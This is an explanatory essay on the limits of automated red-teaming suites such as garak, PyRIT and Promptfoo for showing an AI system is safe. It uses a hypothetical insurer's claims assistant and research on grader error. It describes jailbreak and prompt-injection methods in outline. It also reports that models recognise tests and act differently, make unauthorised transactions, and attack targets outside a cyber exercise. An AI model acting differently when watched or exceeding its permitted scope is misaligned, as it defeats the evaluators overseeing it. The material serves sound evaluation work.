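# Can off-the-shelf automated red-teaming suites show that an AI system is safe?

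## What red-teaming suites do and what safety assurance means

Automated red-teaming suites are ready-made tools that send attack prompts to an AI system, grade the replies and report how many attacks worked. "Red teaming" began as a military term for playing the enemy, and computer security adopted it for staged attacks on networks. With language models, it usually means talking to a model, or planting text where the model will read it, to get the model to do something its operator does not want. A scan is one run of a suite with given settings, and the target is the model or application under attack.

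Decision-makers tend to see the outcome as a single percentage. Suppose a company receives a report that its new AI system passed 98% of red-team tests. What can the company conclude from it?

Microsoft has published a scan with that score. The tester attacked a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, and tried three language models inside it. Attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with hermes3:3b, 2% of the time with llama3.1:8b and never with gpt-4o-mini. The 98% pass therefore came from llama3.1:8b, a small open model, and the tester was a little surprised that it did so well. The perfect score for gpt-4o-mini was partly due to a content filter, which stopped many of the attacks. A manager who saw only the percentages would not know any of this, or which attacks ran, or what counted as a success.

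### The parts of a suite

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) analyzed four open-source suites and found that they all had the same design. An attack source sends prompts to the target, a grader examines each reply, and the suite compiles the failures into a report.

Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a homework tutor trained never to write a pupil's essay might produce one when a pupil asks it to act out a scene in which a student reads a finished essay aloud. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads on someone else's behalf. For example, if an assistant summarises restaurant reviews and one of them tells AI readers to praise the lemon cake, the summary might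 praise it without the user having asked for that or noticing.

Some suites draw their attacks from a fixed list written or collected before the scan. Others instruct a second language model, often with a description of the target, to write attacks during the scan. Brokman and colleagues count a list as fixed even if a language model helped to write it, as long as it was written beforehand. Fixed lists take few resources to use, and they make two scans easy to compare because every version of a system gets the same prompts. However, they become outdated. In the paper that introduced *garak*, one of the best-known suites, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) concede that a set plan can make an audit "brittle" and covers only a limited part of what anyone could type into a model. Attacks written during the scan can be tailored to the application, but no two scans contain quite the same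 prompts. Some attacker models also use each reply to choose the next prompt, which makes them a simple case of an adaptive attacker, meaning a person or program that changes its attacks in response to how the target behaves.

The target can be a bare model or the complete application, including its filters, documents and tools. The two can behave very differently under the same attacks, as Microsoft's test of a content filter showed.

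Graders also come in two main types. A text-matching grader searches the reply for words or patterns. One of garak's looks for phrases that models typically use to announce that a jailbreak has worked, and another checks whether a recommended software package exists in the public catalogue. A language-model grader receives the reply, usually with the attack and a statement of what the target should have done, and classifies the reply as acceptable or not. Both types misjudge some replies. Microsoft's suite, PyRIT, can now show its graders' measured accuracy beside the scan results (Microsoft, 2026).

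The suite uses the grader's verdicts to compute the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded. If 200 attempts on the homework tutor yield 4 essays, the attack success rate is 2% and the pass rate is the remaining 98%. These rates depend on whether the suite counts replies or prompts. By default, garak asks for five replies to each prompt, so 200 attempts may be only 40 prompts. The 4 essays could come from four prompts that each worked once, or from a single prompt that worked four times out of five. In the second case, anyone who knew the prompt could get an essay on most tries, despite the 98% pass rate.

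The report then groups the results, for instance under the ten main risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings of the same results produce different headline figures.

### The main tools at the end of 2026

NVIDIA maintains garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), a free command-line scanner. It is modeled on Nmap, which security staff use to find out what is running on a network. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists fixed, live and adaptive probes among them. The tool can scan anything from a bare model to a full application.

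Derczynski and colleagues, who developed garak, write that it "cannot offer comprehensive answers regarding model security", because nobody can list all the vulnerabilities of even one model, and that it would be "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. They explain that a higher pass rate on a given probe is better than a lower one, but that scores from different probes are not on the same scale.

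To help users interpret results, garak also compares the target with a set of recent models. garak's *Calibration* explains that the score is the target's pass rate on a probe minus the reference models' average, divided by their standard deviation. For example, if those models average 99.5% on a probe, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a target that passes 98% of attempts scores (98 − 99.5)/1 = −1.5, which garak would label much worse than average. On a harder probe, the same 98% could be outstanding.

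PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a free toolkit, now at version 1.2.1, that combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a framework for building custom attacks. The toolkit specialises in multi-turn conversations, in which the grader's score on one reply shapes the next prompt. When Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, it reported that the team had tested one of its Copilot assistants by generating several thousand malicious prompts and grading the replies in hours instead of weeks. The same announcement says PyRIT is "not a replacement for manual red teaming" but points to likely trouble spots, which a specialist then explores.

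Microsoft also sells a hosted scanner built on PyRIT, the AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft's documentation lists limits that a buyer could easily miss. For example, the test for leaks of sensitive data uses invented data, works only in English and tries a single exchange at a time. Because language models grade the responses, Microsoft recommends that a person review the results before acting on them.

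Promptfoo is the tool most closely aimed at developers who want to test their own application. Webster and D'Angelo, who founded the company in 2024, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, so a model developer now owns a popular tool for testing models. The founders have promised to keep it open source and to keep supporting other companies' models. Promptfoo tailors its attacks to the user's description of the application. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls this description the most important part of the set-up and warns that a badly configured scan "will miss vulnerabilities".

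Giskard, from a company of the same name, takes a similar approach. When Brokman and colleagues examined it in 2024, it combined a description of the target with a list of safety requirements, some generated for the specific attack, so an assistant for organising workshops faced attacks about workshops. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists it as an open-source testing library with an accompanying commercial red-teaming platform.

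Dreadnode, which the security firm CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, is one of the purely commercial platforms. According to Agent Security Index, it offers more than 70 attack strategies and 130 scorers. Customers can also let an AI agent choose among them. Dreadnode's *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes an objective stated in ordinary language, assembles and runs the attacks, and writes the report. The report includes charts of attack success and "compliance coverage", according to Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting*.

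### Assurance, and four claims a scan might support

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated safety claim is true. The claim must therefore be stated first, and "98% passed" is only a count of test results. The company in the example could mean any of four claims, and its report supports some much better than others.

The most modest claim is that the system has not got worse since the last version. To test this, a suite keeps every attack that once worked and runs it again after each change, as software engineers have long done with regression tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a framework for turning each red-team finding into such a test, and promises that the issue then "never silently regresses". That promise is a little too strong. Because models answer differently from one run to the next, RAMPART lets engineers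 set a pass threshold, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. A system that slips from safe behaviour in 99% of runs to 90% will usually still pass. But an engineer who records the rates over enough runs can see the slip, so a scan is good evidence for this claim.

A company may instead want to claim that its system resists known attacks. A scan can support that too, but only if the company names the attacks, because success rates can vary widely between them. D'Angelo (2025), one of Promptfoo's founders, ran the suite against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the day of its release. The baseline attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. Adding jailbreak techniques already in the tool raised the rate to 61.0% for single prompts and 78.5% for conversations of several turns. A report covering only the baseline attacks would have shown a pass rate of 95.7%, close to that of the company in the example,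 even though most of the stronger attacks succeeded. D'Angelo called the exercise an early, targeted assessment and "not a full security review".

Buyers often want to know whether one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that attack success rates often cannot support such conclusions because they were measured in different ways. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* lists three common differences: the number of attempts each attack gets, the prompts in the set, and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Two vendors could both advertise that their systems resisted 98% of prompts, when one allowed a single attempt per prompt and the other allowed ten and counted any success as a failure of the system. The second result is far more impressive because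 its system withstood more attempts. Running the same scan unchanged on both systems gives a much better comparison, but only for the attacks in that scan.

When people are told that a system passed, they tend to take this as the last claim, that the system is safe against determined attackers. A determined attacker can use attacks that aren't on the suite's list, can study the particular application for weeks, and may need to succeed only once. For a pass to be strong evidence of safety against such an attacker, the scan would at least have to be good at finding existing weaknesses.

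In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam attack realistic targets. The targets were ten open-source applications built around AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. Each of 46 scenarios had a specific goal, such as getting a shopping agent to email a customer's data to a stranger, and a separate program checked the application's records to see whether it had happened. Three of the tools succeeded in 25.4% of runs and DeepTeam in 21.0%. Between them, the tools succeeded at least once in 18 of the 46 scenarios. None succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home or software for running computer clusters.

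All four tools would have given that banking assistant a perfect score. The score may have been deserved, but a scan with no successful attacks looks the same whether the target is strong or the attacks are weak. The tools were also limited to at most ten turns in a direct conversation and a single planted text otherwise. Zhou and colleagues therefore read a negative result as a failure to demonstrate the attack under those conditions, and do not call the agent secure. The same warning, "A clean run is not a safety certificate", appears as a heading in the documentation for Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents that includes its own red-teaming tool.

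### Routine testing or compliance theater

Supporters of suites argue mainly that they save labor and make testing routine. Human red teams are scarce and slow, and an application may change every week. Microsoft's AI Red Team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that PyRIT moved its work from fully manual probing to probing supported by automation, and that testing at scale lets it estimate how likely a failure is, which a handful of manual attempts cannot do. Suites also reach people who would never hire a red team. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for a team that has just shipped an internal chatbot, has never heard of jailbreaking, and wants to test the model today on hardware it already owns. Without a suite, such a team would probably do no adversarial testing. Microsoft wants safety to become "a continuous engineering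 discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint", and automatic checks on every change are the obvious way to achieve that.

Critics answer that a passing scan is compliance theater, which satisfies a requirement without reducing the underlying risk. The company usually picks the suite, the attacks and the settings, and it has an incentive to choose a scan it will pass. Once a customer or auditor accepts the percentage, nobody has much reason to look for what the scan missed. The payment card industry requires many merchants to pass security scans and has a long record relevant to this criticism. Some toolmakers share the concern. Derczynski and colleagues argue that reducing security to attack success rates misses the purpose of red teaming, which they see as an open-ended search that should lead to better decisions.

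Supporters and critics are often discussing different claims. The supporters' best examples concern regressions and known attacks, where suites do well, while the charge of theater is strongest when a company offers the same scan as proof against determined attackers. Sales material sometimes blurs the two claims. On the page for its hosted scanner, Microsoft tells customers that they can log and track findings over time, "ensuring compliance and continuous risk mitigation". Further down the page, in a disclaimer attached to the list of actions an agent should never take, Microsoft states that using the product "doesn't guarantee compliance".

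## Setting up a scan: the claim, the target and the configuration

Before a pass rate can support any claim, someone has to decide what the scan will attack and how. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) puts planning, reconnaissance and mapping the system's points of attack before any attempt to exploit it. A ready-made suite lets its user skip those stages because it can run on its default settings.

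Imagine an insurer with a claims assistant on its website. The assistant can look up a customer's policy, read the invoices and letters that customers upload, and issue refunds. The insurer's security team runs a suite that sends it 600 attack prompts, once each. The grader flags 12 attacks as successful, so the attack success rate is 2% and the pass rate is 98%. 100 of the prompts seek an improper refund, and the grader flags none of those. The team wants to tell the board that nobody can talk the assistant into paying out money it shouldn't. Whether 0 out of 100 supports that claim depends largely on how the team set up the scan.

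### Who is attacking, and what counts as harm

The team should start by writing down who might try to get an improper refund and exactly what counts as one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such a description a threat model. It covers the system, its possible weaknesses and the situations in which those weaknesses could do damage, including the people involved. Testers can then tell which tests are in scope and which replies are failures.

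CSET gives two examples from real exercises. In one, an attacker uses hidden instructions to make a company's assistant send out private data. In the other, someone with no legal background gets false legal advice from a chatbot, uses it in court and risks a fine. The legal case has no attacker, and that chatbot would score very well on a scan full of data-theft prompts because none of them is an innocent request for legal advice.

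The insurer has to consider several kinds of people. A customer might exaggerate a claim, a stranger might have someone else's policy number, and a repair shop might add a line to its invoice meant for the assistant, not the customer. An honest customer with a muddled claim could also receive two refunds for one broken window. If all 100 refund prompts imitate the exaggerating customer, the clean result doesn't show how the assistant would handle the repair shop's invoice.

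The definition of harm needs the same care. If a refund counts as improper only when the assistant announces it, a reply such as "I've noted your request" passes even if the payment has gone through. Counting a refund as improper when money leaves the insurer's account requires the team to check payment records as well as replies.

A broad threat model can reveal dangers that nobody had ranked highly, but it leaves fewer tests for each. For a claim about refunds, the insurer would do better to test fewer threats in more depth. It also has to choose a suite that suits its purpose, because toolmakers build assumptions about attackers into their products. CSET gives the example of a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential data. The results provide little evidence about whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning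 user. CSET warns that using tools that don't match the concern can create "a false sense of security".

### The bare model or the whole assistant

Scanning the bare model is quick and cheap, and it can't issue a refund by accident. It is also a sensible way to compare models before building anything. OpenAI did something similar for the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking the model without the safeguards that surround it in production. The company notes that the results cover only "one layer of robustness".

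The insurer, however, wants to make a claim about the finished assistant. A bare model has no refund tool, so it can only decline a request for a refund or falsely say it has issued one. No money can move in any of the 100 refund tests, even if the finished assistant would issue a refund at the first request. Beginners can easily end up with this mismatch between claim and target. Aracan's tutorial for the team with the new chatbot starts with a single prompt-injection probe aimed at the model, which is a fine way to learn how garak works but reveals little about the chatbot.

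The model's version is also part of the target. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main points of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on November 17, including that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the new models and adjusted how they handle high-risk requests. An insurer that scanned its assistant in October and then switched to the newer model could not assume that the 98% still held.

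### Filters, instructions, tools and documents

Even a team that scans the complete application has to decide which parts of it to switch on.

Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. A scan with the filters on shows what a customer would encounter, and repeating it with them off shows how much the result depends on them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing several versions of the model on a biosecurity task that it should refuse. Every version tested with the full production safeguards refused, but an early version tested with the system-level filters off rarely did. Testing only with the safeguards on would have produced a perfect score and missed this weakness in the model itself. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

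The insurer should therefore run the scan with the filters on and off if it can. If it can run only one scan, it should keep the filters on, since the safety claim is about the assistant that customers use, and record that it did so. The filters must also be the ones in the live product. If the team later loosens them because they block too many honest insurance claims, the old score will make the assistant look safer than it is.

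The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. GPT-6 Astra improved less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. How much the same instructions help can therefore depend on both the model and the kind of harm.

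Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If the insurer's testers clarify the system prompt for the scan but forget to update the live assistant, they will have tested a safer product than the one customers use.

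Tools are harder to test because they have real effects. A scan with the live refund tool might send real money to an invented customer, but with the tool off, no refund attack can succeed. A reasonable compromise is to connect the assistant to a dummy payment system that records each refund but moves no money. The dummy should otherwise behave like the real system. If it rejects every request with an error message, the refund tests will pass even if the assistant is vulnerable, just as they would with the tool off.

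The same applies to documents and data. An assistant that receives no uploaded invoices during the scan cannot follow instructions hidden in one. It also can't reveal another customer's policy if the test database contains only one customer. Scanners for ordinary websites similarly miss flaws on pages they never reach.

### Which attacks, how many, and in what form

Most suites offer a menu of attack categories. Selecting as many as the budget allows helps to find unexpected weaknesses, but the overall pass rate then depends on the mix. In the insurer's scan, all 12 successful attacks came from the 500 prompts that had nothing to do with refunds, a rate of 2.4%. If the team adds another 600 prompts that ask for hateful jokes, and the assistant refuses them all, the overall pass rate rises from 98% to 99%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Reporting each category separately avoids this,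 as long as each has enough prompts to be worth reporting.

More prompts in a category make a rare weakness more likely to show up, but they also require more model usage and more hours of reading replies. A set of 100 prompts may also cover far fewer than 100 ideas. If a suite reworded each of five refund stories 20 times, the insurer has tested those five stories rather thoroughly but no others.

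The next choice is whether to test with single messages or conversations. Single messages are cheap to run and easy to repeat and grade. However, CSET points out that tools built around a fixed set of prompts may be unable to test behavior over several turns. This limitation can matter a lot. In D'Angelo's scan of GPT-5.2, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more often than single prompts.

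A more basic problem for a refund assistant is that a single-message attack ends before the assistant could make the mistake. A well-designed assistant will ask for a policy number, look up the policy and perhaps ask what happened before it pays anything. The attack ends when the assistant asks for the policy number, and the grader marks that response as a pass.

The language of a scan is easy to overlook. If a fifth of the insurer's customers write in Spanish, a scan in English doesn't show whether the filters and instructions work for them. A team that speaks only English still has a good reason to scan in English, because it can check the replies itself.

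### A real configuration: NVISO's access-control test

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, published by the security firm NVISO, describes a scan in enough detail to follow most of these choices. In it, the consultant Tanguy Snoeck attacks a small chatbot that he made vulnerable on purpose. Its three tools report the weather, fetch documents from a company's SharePoint storage and send email. All three return made-up data.

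The chatbot has two users. The administrator may use every tool, while the test user may only check the weather. The application adds a short note to each message with the sender's role and permissions. Nothing else enforces the rules. The code never checks whether the test user may open a document, so anyone who can persuade the model to fetch one will get it.

The scan's threat model is therefore a user with a limited account who tries to use tools meant for someone else. Snoeck scanned the whole application, with the permission note in place and the mock tools connected. In Promptfoo, a plugin generates attacks aimed at one kind of weakness, and a strategy determines how the suite delivers them. Snoeck chose three plugins, which test whether users can reach functions or see records they shouldn't, or act outside their assigned role. At first he used no extra strategy.

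Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of the tests passed. Snoeck then read the results and found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66% and doubled the failure rate. Those percentages fit 14 and 13 passes out of 15 tests. If there were 15 tests, each one accounted for almost seven percentage points, and the grader had missed one of only two successful attacks.

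In one of the breaks, a user who was only allowed to ask about the weather received the contents of what the chatbot presented as a file on airline contract rates. The chatbot had refused a broadly similar request for a confidential file about mergers.

Snoeck then ran the same tests with a strategy that keeps revising an attack over repeated tries. After he corrected the grader's mistakes, the pass rate was 73.3%, which fits 11 out of 15. The repeated tries may have helped the attacks, but a difference of two tests could easily be luck, and NVISO cautions that a strategy will not always produce more breaks.

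The scan found a real flaw, but the percentage describes it poorly. The application's only access control was a note that the model did not always follow, yet a manager who read "93% passed" might conclude that access control mostly worked and needed some polishing. A single confirmed break is enough to show that the code needs a permission check, and once the code has one, it no longer matters how persuasive the test user is.

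NVISO hoped that the three plugins together would give "complete test coverage" of access control. That seems optimistic, because the attacks it shows are all messages typed by the user. The chatbot also reads documents, and someone could plant instructions in one for the chatbot to read during an administrator's session.

The insurer first needs to find out whether the limits on refunds are in the payment software or only in the system prompt. If the software blocks any payment above what the policy allows, a clever prompt can do much less damage.

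### What the insurer's scan left out

Suppose the insurer's team scanned the right target, a copy of the whole assistant with the live filters and system prompt, and a dummy payment system. But it used the suite's default settings for the attacks. Defaults vary between tools, but in this example each attack is a single message in English, typed by the customer and sent once. The table lists several ways someone might get an improper refund, and the 100 refund prompts tested only the one in the top row.

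| Route to an improper refund | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| A customer demands it in one English message | The default settings |
| A customer builds up a false story over several messages | Multi-turn attacks |
| A customer does either of these in Spanish | Spanish prompts, and a grader that can judge Spanish replies |
| A customer sends the same request until it works | Several attempts with each prompt |
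| A repair shop hides instructions in an invoice | Attacks planted in uploaded documents |
| A stranger claims on somebody else's policy | At least two test customers with separate policies |
| An honest customer's confusing claim is paid twice | Ordinary conversations with no attack in them |

So far, the team can tell the board only that the grader found no improper refund in 100 single-message attempts in English. That is a much weaker claim than "nobody can talk the assistant into giving one".

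Better coverage need not require a much larger scan. The team used 500 of its 600 prompts on topics other than refunds, although the board cared about refunds. It could move 300 of those to the untested rows and still have 200 to look for unexpected problems elsewhere. Conversations use more model time than single messages, so the team might have to reduce the total slightly. The last row covers an honest customer, so it needs a different kind of test from a red-teaming suite, which sends attacks.

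### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen configuration can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. One of its responses to safety researchers included the line "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

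OpenAI has found the same tendency in its models. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41.1% at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

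The trend continued in November, when OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra did not always mention it when it recognised a test. If he is right, counts of recognised tests based on the chain of thought are too low.

OpenAI compares these results to those of a contaminated test, whose questions the model has already seen in training. In both cases the score may not carry over to ordinary use. The error can go either way, because a model might behave better than usual when it expects to be graded, or be careless when it thinks nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra consider that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly point out mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

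There is also some evidence that test recognition does not explain all of the improvement. In the simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test, the reduction was about 57%. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from the model behaving better when it showed such signs, although it may have recognised some tests without showing it.

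Most of this research concerns models that misbehave on their own initiative, and it probably matters less for crude jailbreaks. If a prompt is obviously an attack, the model should refuse it whether or not the attacker is a tester. The insurer's harder cases are plausible requests, where the right answer depends on whether the customer, the policy and the damage are real. A claim from "Test User" on policy number 12345 might get an unusually strict reply, or an unusually generous one because no real money is at stake.

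Testers can make such clues rarer. For its simulated coding work, OpenAI took real past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last step and had the new model continue from there. It then showed another model the real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The insurer could do the same with old claims, after changing the names and account details, and put its refund attacks into the final messages. Even that will not remove every clue. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognition in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of OpenAI's original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

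## Checking the attacks and the automatic grader

The insurer's scan produces 600 prompts, 600 replies and 12 flags. Somebody should read many of the prompts and replies before anyone quotes the 2% attack success rate. Some prompts may not have been attacks in any useful sense, and the grader may have missed successes or flagged harmless replies. NVISO's consultant caught one missed success by reading, and it doubled the failure rate.

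### Four suites and the same four models

In late 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested four language models with garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a suite from Meta that focuses on dangerous or insecure code. They sent about 5,000 attack prompts. No answer key existed, so they labelled 1,045 replies by hand to check the suites' verdicts. The results are for old versions of the tools. Since then, garak has gone from version 0.9 to 0.18 and PyRIT from 0.2 to 1.2.

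The table shows how often each suite judged its jailbreaks successful.

| Suite | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45% | 47% | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30.04% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.66% | 10% | 17.78% | 7.78% |

Jailbreaks of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, worked more than half the time with garak and about one time in thirteen with Giskard. One company could have reported a pass rate of 45% and another 92% for the same model. The weakest model also varied by suite. Jailbreaks worked most often on Command R in three of the suites, but in PyRIT it had the second-lowest jailbreak rate, and jailbreaks worked on Mistral Small more than three times as often as on any other model.

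These figures measure different things because each suite used a different definition of a jailbreak. garak's category included role-play prompts, disguised text and questions that a model should decline to answer. Giskard's had a fixed set of prompt injections and a test that added control characters, such as backspaces, to see whether the reply changed significantly. A model could fail that test merely because the extra characters confused it. For some attacks, PyRIT and Giskard supplied only instructions, so the researchers had to build those attacks themselves.

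Each suite then graded its own attacks, so garak's high rate could come from better attacks, a looser definition of success or a less accurate grader. Brokman and colleagues credit the quality of the attacks. Grader error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper puts the margin of error for GPT-4o jailbreaks at 16.8% for garak and 3.1% for Giskard. Even if garak's rate were overstated and Giskard's understated by those full margins, the rates would be about 38% and 11%.

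Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). The four suites fail the first condition, so their scores would not be comparable even with perfect graders.

Published attack success rates are not always comparable. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a paper reported that its jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and a rival method 31%. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request (eight replies under each of 49 settings), while the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works one time in a hundred will almost certainly work at least once.

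Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, varied the number of attempts allowed for two attacks, one that keeps rewording a request and one that places it in a fictional story. On one model, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies and the story attack could use one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could use up to five. The second test also reduced the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal. Still, anyone who read only the first result would have chosen the wrong attack for a scan limited to five tries.

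### Reading the prompts

An attack can be counted as a success even when nothing bad has happened. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Even with no jailbreak added, the reported success rates ran from 31% for one model to 52% for another, and reached 94% in one category. Some of the prompts seem harmless, which helps explain these rates. Examples include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Ten of the prompts were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two.

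Harmless prompts like these make a system look less safe than it is. A company hoping to pass a scan has more reason to worry about prompts that cannot succeed, because they make its system look safer than it is. If 30 of the insurer's 100 refund prompts ask for a refund on a cancelled flight, and the assistant can only pay insurance claims, it will decline all 30. The scan will count these as passes, but only the other 70 prompts will have tested what the board cares about.

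Reading 100 short prompts takes perhaps an hour. For each one, the team should ask whether the result would count as an improper refund under its own definition if the assistant complied fully with the prompt. If not, the prompt should not count towards the refund result. If the suite writes new attacks during each scan, the team has to repeat this check, though a random sample may be enough once the prompts have proved sensible a few times.

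An attack that looks reasonable can still fail when it reaches the model. One of the attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' study translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The researchers read 50 of one model's final replies, one for each request. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, presumably because it treated translation as the task. A person can easily see that those attacks failed, but a grader that checks only for refusal phrases counts all 31 as successes because the replies contain none.

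### How graders make mistakes

Brokman and colleagues found errors in the graders of all four suites. One of Giskard's text-matching graders treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it recorded a reply as safe when the target had said it was willing to produce unethical content. One of garak's graders looked for the name of the character that the attack had told the target to play, followed by a colon. The target took on the role but left out the colon, so the grader counted the attack as a failure.

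Language-model graders can take a word's context into account, but they also made mistakes. In a conversation run by PyRIT, the target answered one question twice, first with a refusal and then with advice on hiding one's tracks online. The grader identified the harmful advice but misinterpreted its instructions and treated any refusal as making the whole reply safe. With CyberSecEval, a grader passed code that did what the attacker had asked, and gave no explanation from which the researchers could tell why.

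Giskard also produced a false alarm. The target correctly refused to teach someone how to hack a school's computer system, but the grader failed the reply because it didn't offer a way to report problems. Giskard had generated that requirement even though the target was described as working without any outside mechanisms.

The largest margin of error was 26%, for garak's attempts to get Command R to continue or agree with objectionable text. Brokman and colleagues say this corresponds to "a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks", which probably means that the grader missed 37% of the attacks that had worked. Many of the other margins were much smaller. But the researchers left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous, so grading was easier than it would be in a real scan.

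Brokman and colleagues propose that a suite should count as a test for a kind of weakness only if its grader recognises that weakness accurately enough. This rule would also be useful to buyers. A vendor may advertise hundreds of attacks, but an attack adds little to a scan if the grader cannot detect when it has worked.

### Are newer graders better?

They are better on average, but how much better depends heavily on the attack. Some of the same Fujitsu researchers returned to the question with a newer version of garak in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and graded each reply twice, once with garak's default graders, which mostly match text, and once with the language model Grok-4.1. Changing only the grader changed the verdict on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half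 in six of them.

To find out which verdicts were right, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.2, to check the replies in those 22 categories. By its judgment, the default graders were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. In a category called Misleading, the default grader was right only 2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for Grok-4.1. But the default was more accurate in four categories, including one that tests whether a model will reproduce text from its training data, where it was right 88% of the time and Grok-4.1 79%.

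This suggests choosing a grader separately for each kind of attack. Replacing all the default graders raised the cost of a scan by $5.25 and gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Replacing only the 17 with the largest potential gains gave 89.9%. In the category called Topic, no grader scored above 62.5%. Erez and colleagues suspect that when every grader does badly, the attack may lack a clear definition of success and need rewriting more than a better grader.

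The reference verdicts also came from a language model, GPT-5.2, so the researchers compared 200 of them with the first author's own labels and found 93% agreement. In the other 14 cases, GPT-5.2 counted a failed attack as a success ten times and missed a successful attack four times. This agreement is respectable, but one person's labels on 200 replies cannot show how well GPT-5.2 grades every kind of attack.

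An accuracy of 89% is less impressive when compared with the insurer's results. If only 2% of attacks succeed, a grader that labels every reply safe is right 98% of the time but misses every successful attack. The team therefore needs to know both the share of successful attacks that the grader misses and the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags.

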